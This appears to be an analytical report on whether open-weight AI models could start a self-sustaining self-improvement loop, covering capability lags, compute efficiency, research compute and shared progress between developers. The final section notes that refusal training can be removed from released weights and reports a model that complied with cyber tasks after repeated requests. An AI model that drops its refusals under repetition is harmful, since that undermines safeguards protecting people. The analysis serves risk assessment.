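If a self-sustaining loop starts, it will most likely start inside a company with a great many chips and a closed model, meaning one whose weights it keeps private. One argument holds that the loop would not stay there for long:

1. Some level of model capability is enough to start a self-sustaining loop.
2. The best closed models will reach that level.
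3. Open-weight models reach whatever level closed models have reached within months.
4. Anyone who downloads such a model can supply everything else the loop needs.

If all of this is right, almost anyone could start such a loop within months of the first company.

The capability a model needs depends on the tools, people and chips available, so a model that is good enough inside a large company may not be good enough elsewhere. Any claim about whether closed models will reach the threshold is a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the leading loop is a little over halfway to the acceleration threshold, but they don't rule out that it will cross soon.

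An open-weight Qwen model has already crossed the lower bar, the improvement threshold, by powering a scaffold loop that made large gains. Whether open-weight models could cross the acceleration threshold is disputed, and depends mostly on how far they lag behind closed models and on what people who download them can add.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). For each day in that period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better on the ECI. An estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2025 had put the average lag at three months.

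Their test for whether an open-weight model had caught up is lenient. They recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

At about 14 ECI points a year, four months of progress is about five points. But Edwards and Emberson also measured the gap directly and found an average of eight points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). The lenient test probably explains most of the difference, because six months of progress is seven points. Eight is the better figure to use, and it is about the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

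The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

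Research is also long and has many steps, so a lag that grows with task length would put open-weight models at a disadvantage. But AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it used few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

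The cyber lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it had narrowed by mid-2026, though it may not have narrowed since. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

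*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, based on a different index and current on 3 December. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

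| What the estimate measures | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability (another index) | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

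These figures don't show a clear trend, because the methods differ too much. Raschka counts from the day of a release, when the lag is shortest, while Edwards and Emberson average the lag over every day, including the weeks when the best open-weight model is getting old.

All the estimates compare publicly available models. Companies do their research with their internal models, which may be better, so open-weight models probably lag the models that would run a company's loop by longer than estimated. The estimates also don't measure skill at AI research. The closest measure of that is AI4AI-Bench, on which the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the two best closed models.

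Suppose the threshold is a fixed level of capability, and open-weight models are eight points below it when a closed model reaches it. If the open-weight models improve by 14 points a year, they would reach it about seven months later, even if the closed model has pulled far ahead by then.

### Catching up and leading

Open-weight developers have kept the lag short with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 looks almost nine times as efficient as GPT-5 in its use of training compute, after correcting for the two-point difference using the relation between compute and ECI scores that Cunningham and colleagues use.

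It is tempting to conclude that algorithms improve ninefold in half a year when a developer is catching up. That would be a mistake. Alibaba released an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, two weeks *before* GPT-5. It used about a fourteenth of the compute and scored 146, so by the same calculation it was already seven times as efficient. Most of the apparent gain was there before the catching up began. (Epoch AI also labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative".)

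Comparing open-weight models with each other gives a much lower rate of efficiency growth. From DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 to Kimi K2.5, training compute rose by less than half, and the score rose by six points. The extra compute should account for about 2.4 of those points, and the rest implies that efficiency grew about 2.3-fold a year. Starting from Qwen3-235B instead gives 1.4-fold a year. The scores are uncertain by several points, so neither estimate is very reliable, but both are below the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues use for the frontier.

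Some of that progress may also have come from closed models. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months if the defences work.

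A distilled model that is capable enough can start a loop even though it learned its skills from another model. But the lag between open-weight models and the models they copy is then a poor guide to what happens next. Open-weight developers who progress quickly because they have something to copy would slow down once they caught up, and a self-sustaining loop would have to carry them forward from there.

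### Improvements that need large training runs

People with few chips may also get less out of new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped out its components one at a time for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual effects gave an expected 21.7-fold efficiency gain over a model with the older LSTM architecture, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test, the researchers found a total gain of less than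 a hundredfold in small training runs.

They found the missing progress in changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that the LSTM did to reach a fairly easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

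Cunningham and colleagues put efficiency growth at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, respectively.

A slower rate makes the threshold harder to reach. If research effort triples every year in both settings, the return to research, r, is 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 at small scale. With Cunningham and colleagues' other figures unchanged, progress would accelerate only if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by about 20% at the frontier, or about 50% at small scale. Nobody has measured how fast effort grows at small scale, so these numbers show only the direction of the difference.

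This is a problem for a university department or a hobbyist, but probably much less of one for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took over a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4, far more than the small-scale experiments used.

Small groups also benefit from past discoveries, since a downloaded model already includes them. New ideas are harder, because small groups might not be able to see their benefits. The transformer is a mildly encouraging example. Its eightfold advantage in small runs is less than its advantage in large ones, but a small group would almost certainly have noticed it.

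### What a downloaded model comes without

A model's weights are the result of its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, and the other 90% for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the final run, but not the capacity to repeat the rest of the research.

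A well-funded group with 1,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about five and a half months. Experiments would take another four years if they needed the usual nine times as much compute. A department with eight such chips would need 57 years for the training run alone.

People who download an open-weight model can rewrite its scaffold or continue training from the released weights, both of which cost far less than training a model from scratch. But in the retraining loops that researchers have tested on fixed questions, gains tend to level off, and a scaffold loop doesn't change the weights. Almost no downloaders can run the full research loop, which includes new architectures and new pre-training runs.

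Low prices partly make up for open-weight models' lag in capability. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts. With a reliable verifier, that many attempts could be worth more than a few months' lead in capability. But the saving applies only to running the model and doesn't reduce the cost of a large experiment.

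Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. If this continues, home computers could run a model as capable as the one that first started a self-sustaining loop within a year of that loop starting. Each computer would have the equivalent of roughly one good AI researcher, but not the computing power for large experiments.

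The companies that make open-weight models are in a much better position because they have researchers and chips as well as weights, but they may not have enough chips. Z.ai has delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, but Huawei's next chip does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's newest does 50 quadrillion when running models.

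Whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments is still an open question. If they can't, a better model won't take these companies across the threshold.

### Groups that share their improvements

So far the argument has been about one group at a time, but Burtsev shows that a network of groups can be supercritical even if each group is subcritical on its own.

Take two groups with a ratio of 0.7 each, so that an improvement in one group's AI offsets only 70% of the added difficulty of further progress. Now let each group also benefit from the other's improvements, enough to offset another 40%. If one group makes an initial gain of 10 points, the following rounds look like this:

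| Round | First group | Second group | Total | First group without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.4 |

The total grows by 10% each round, because 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. For a larger network, Burtsev uses the same eigenvalue test that Davidson and colleagues apply to sectors such as software and chips.

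As with those sectors, help has to flow both ways. Suppose a closed company's improvements contribute 0.8 to an open-weight developer, and only 0.1 comes back. The combined ratio is then 0.98, just below the threshold. It rises to 1.1 if 0.2 comes back, and falls to 0.7, the same as with no exchange at all, if nothing does. An open-weight developer that only follows the frontier therefore adds nothing to the strength of the loop, however quickly it follows.

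Burtsev simulates three arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, the developers are all below the threshold but share a lot. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort but pass improvements to each other slowly and unevenly.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay in feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
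|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open developers | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In Burtsev's simulation, open developers reach superintelligence about four years before closed laboratories, even though they put in 20% less effort and take longer to benefit from each improvement. But Burtsev set the strength of sharing by hand, so the result shows what strong sharing would do and is not evidence that open-weight developers share that strongly.

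The links may be weaker than they look. Adding the 0.4 to the 0.7, as in the example, makes sense only if the other group's improvements do something that a group's own improvements don't. If both groups build similar models, each researcher will use the better one, so having a second good model helps little. Sharing adds more when groups work on different things, for example when one contributes a better verifier and another a faster way to train.

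Sharing can also be slow. If the combined ratio is 1.1 and an improvement takes half a year to affect research, Burtsev's equations imply that a small lead over the expected path would take at least about 3.6 years to double. Such a community would be supercritical, but its progress would look much like ordinary progress.

To find out whether a real community is above the threshold, someone would have to measure how much its members contribute to one another's progress. Burtsev lists three quantities to measure: the causal effect of better AI on research productivity, the share of improvements that reach the next model, and how far improvements spread between organisations. Open-weight models make some of this easier to study. Researchers could give similar teams the same budget and research problem, let some use the newest open-weight model from another developer, and restrict the rest to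 their own models. The difference in the teams' results would directly estimate how much one developer's model helps another's research. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether that effect is growing.

A developer's announcement that its model helped build the next one would be much weaker evidence. It would establish that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. To measure the strength, we would need the developer to publish the resources the same work requires with and without the model.

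### After the release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use a model, add safeguards when problems appear, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer that releases the weights gives up these options permanently. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse some requests doesn't help much, because anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but it complied after a few repeated requests.

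Retraining can also make a model better at a particular job. A self-improvement loop needs skill at AI research and little else, so a group could sacrifice a model's general knowledge or conversational ability to make it better at optimising training code. A model's score on general benchmarks at release may therefore underestimate how useful it could become to a loop.

Better tools have a similar effect, even when the weights stay the same. A model that is safely below the threshold at release could be above it two years later, with a better scaffold, a better verifier and cheaper chips. This would matter a great deal if developers stopped releasing weights because the next models were too dangerous, since the last release would still be available and people would keep improving the tools and chips used to run it. Normally it would hardly matter, because newer open-weight models would have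 overtaken the old one by then.

In cybersecurity, AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar ones become available without safeguards. The lag could also provide time to prepare for self-improvement, but only if the first company to cross the threshold noticed and told others. A crossing may show few signs at first, so a lag of three to seven months could easily end before anyone noticed the crossing.
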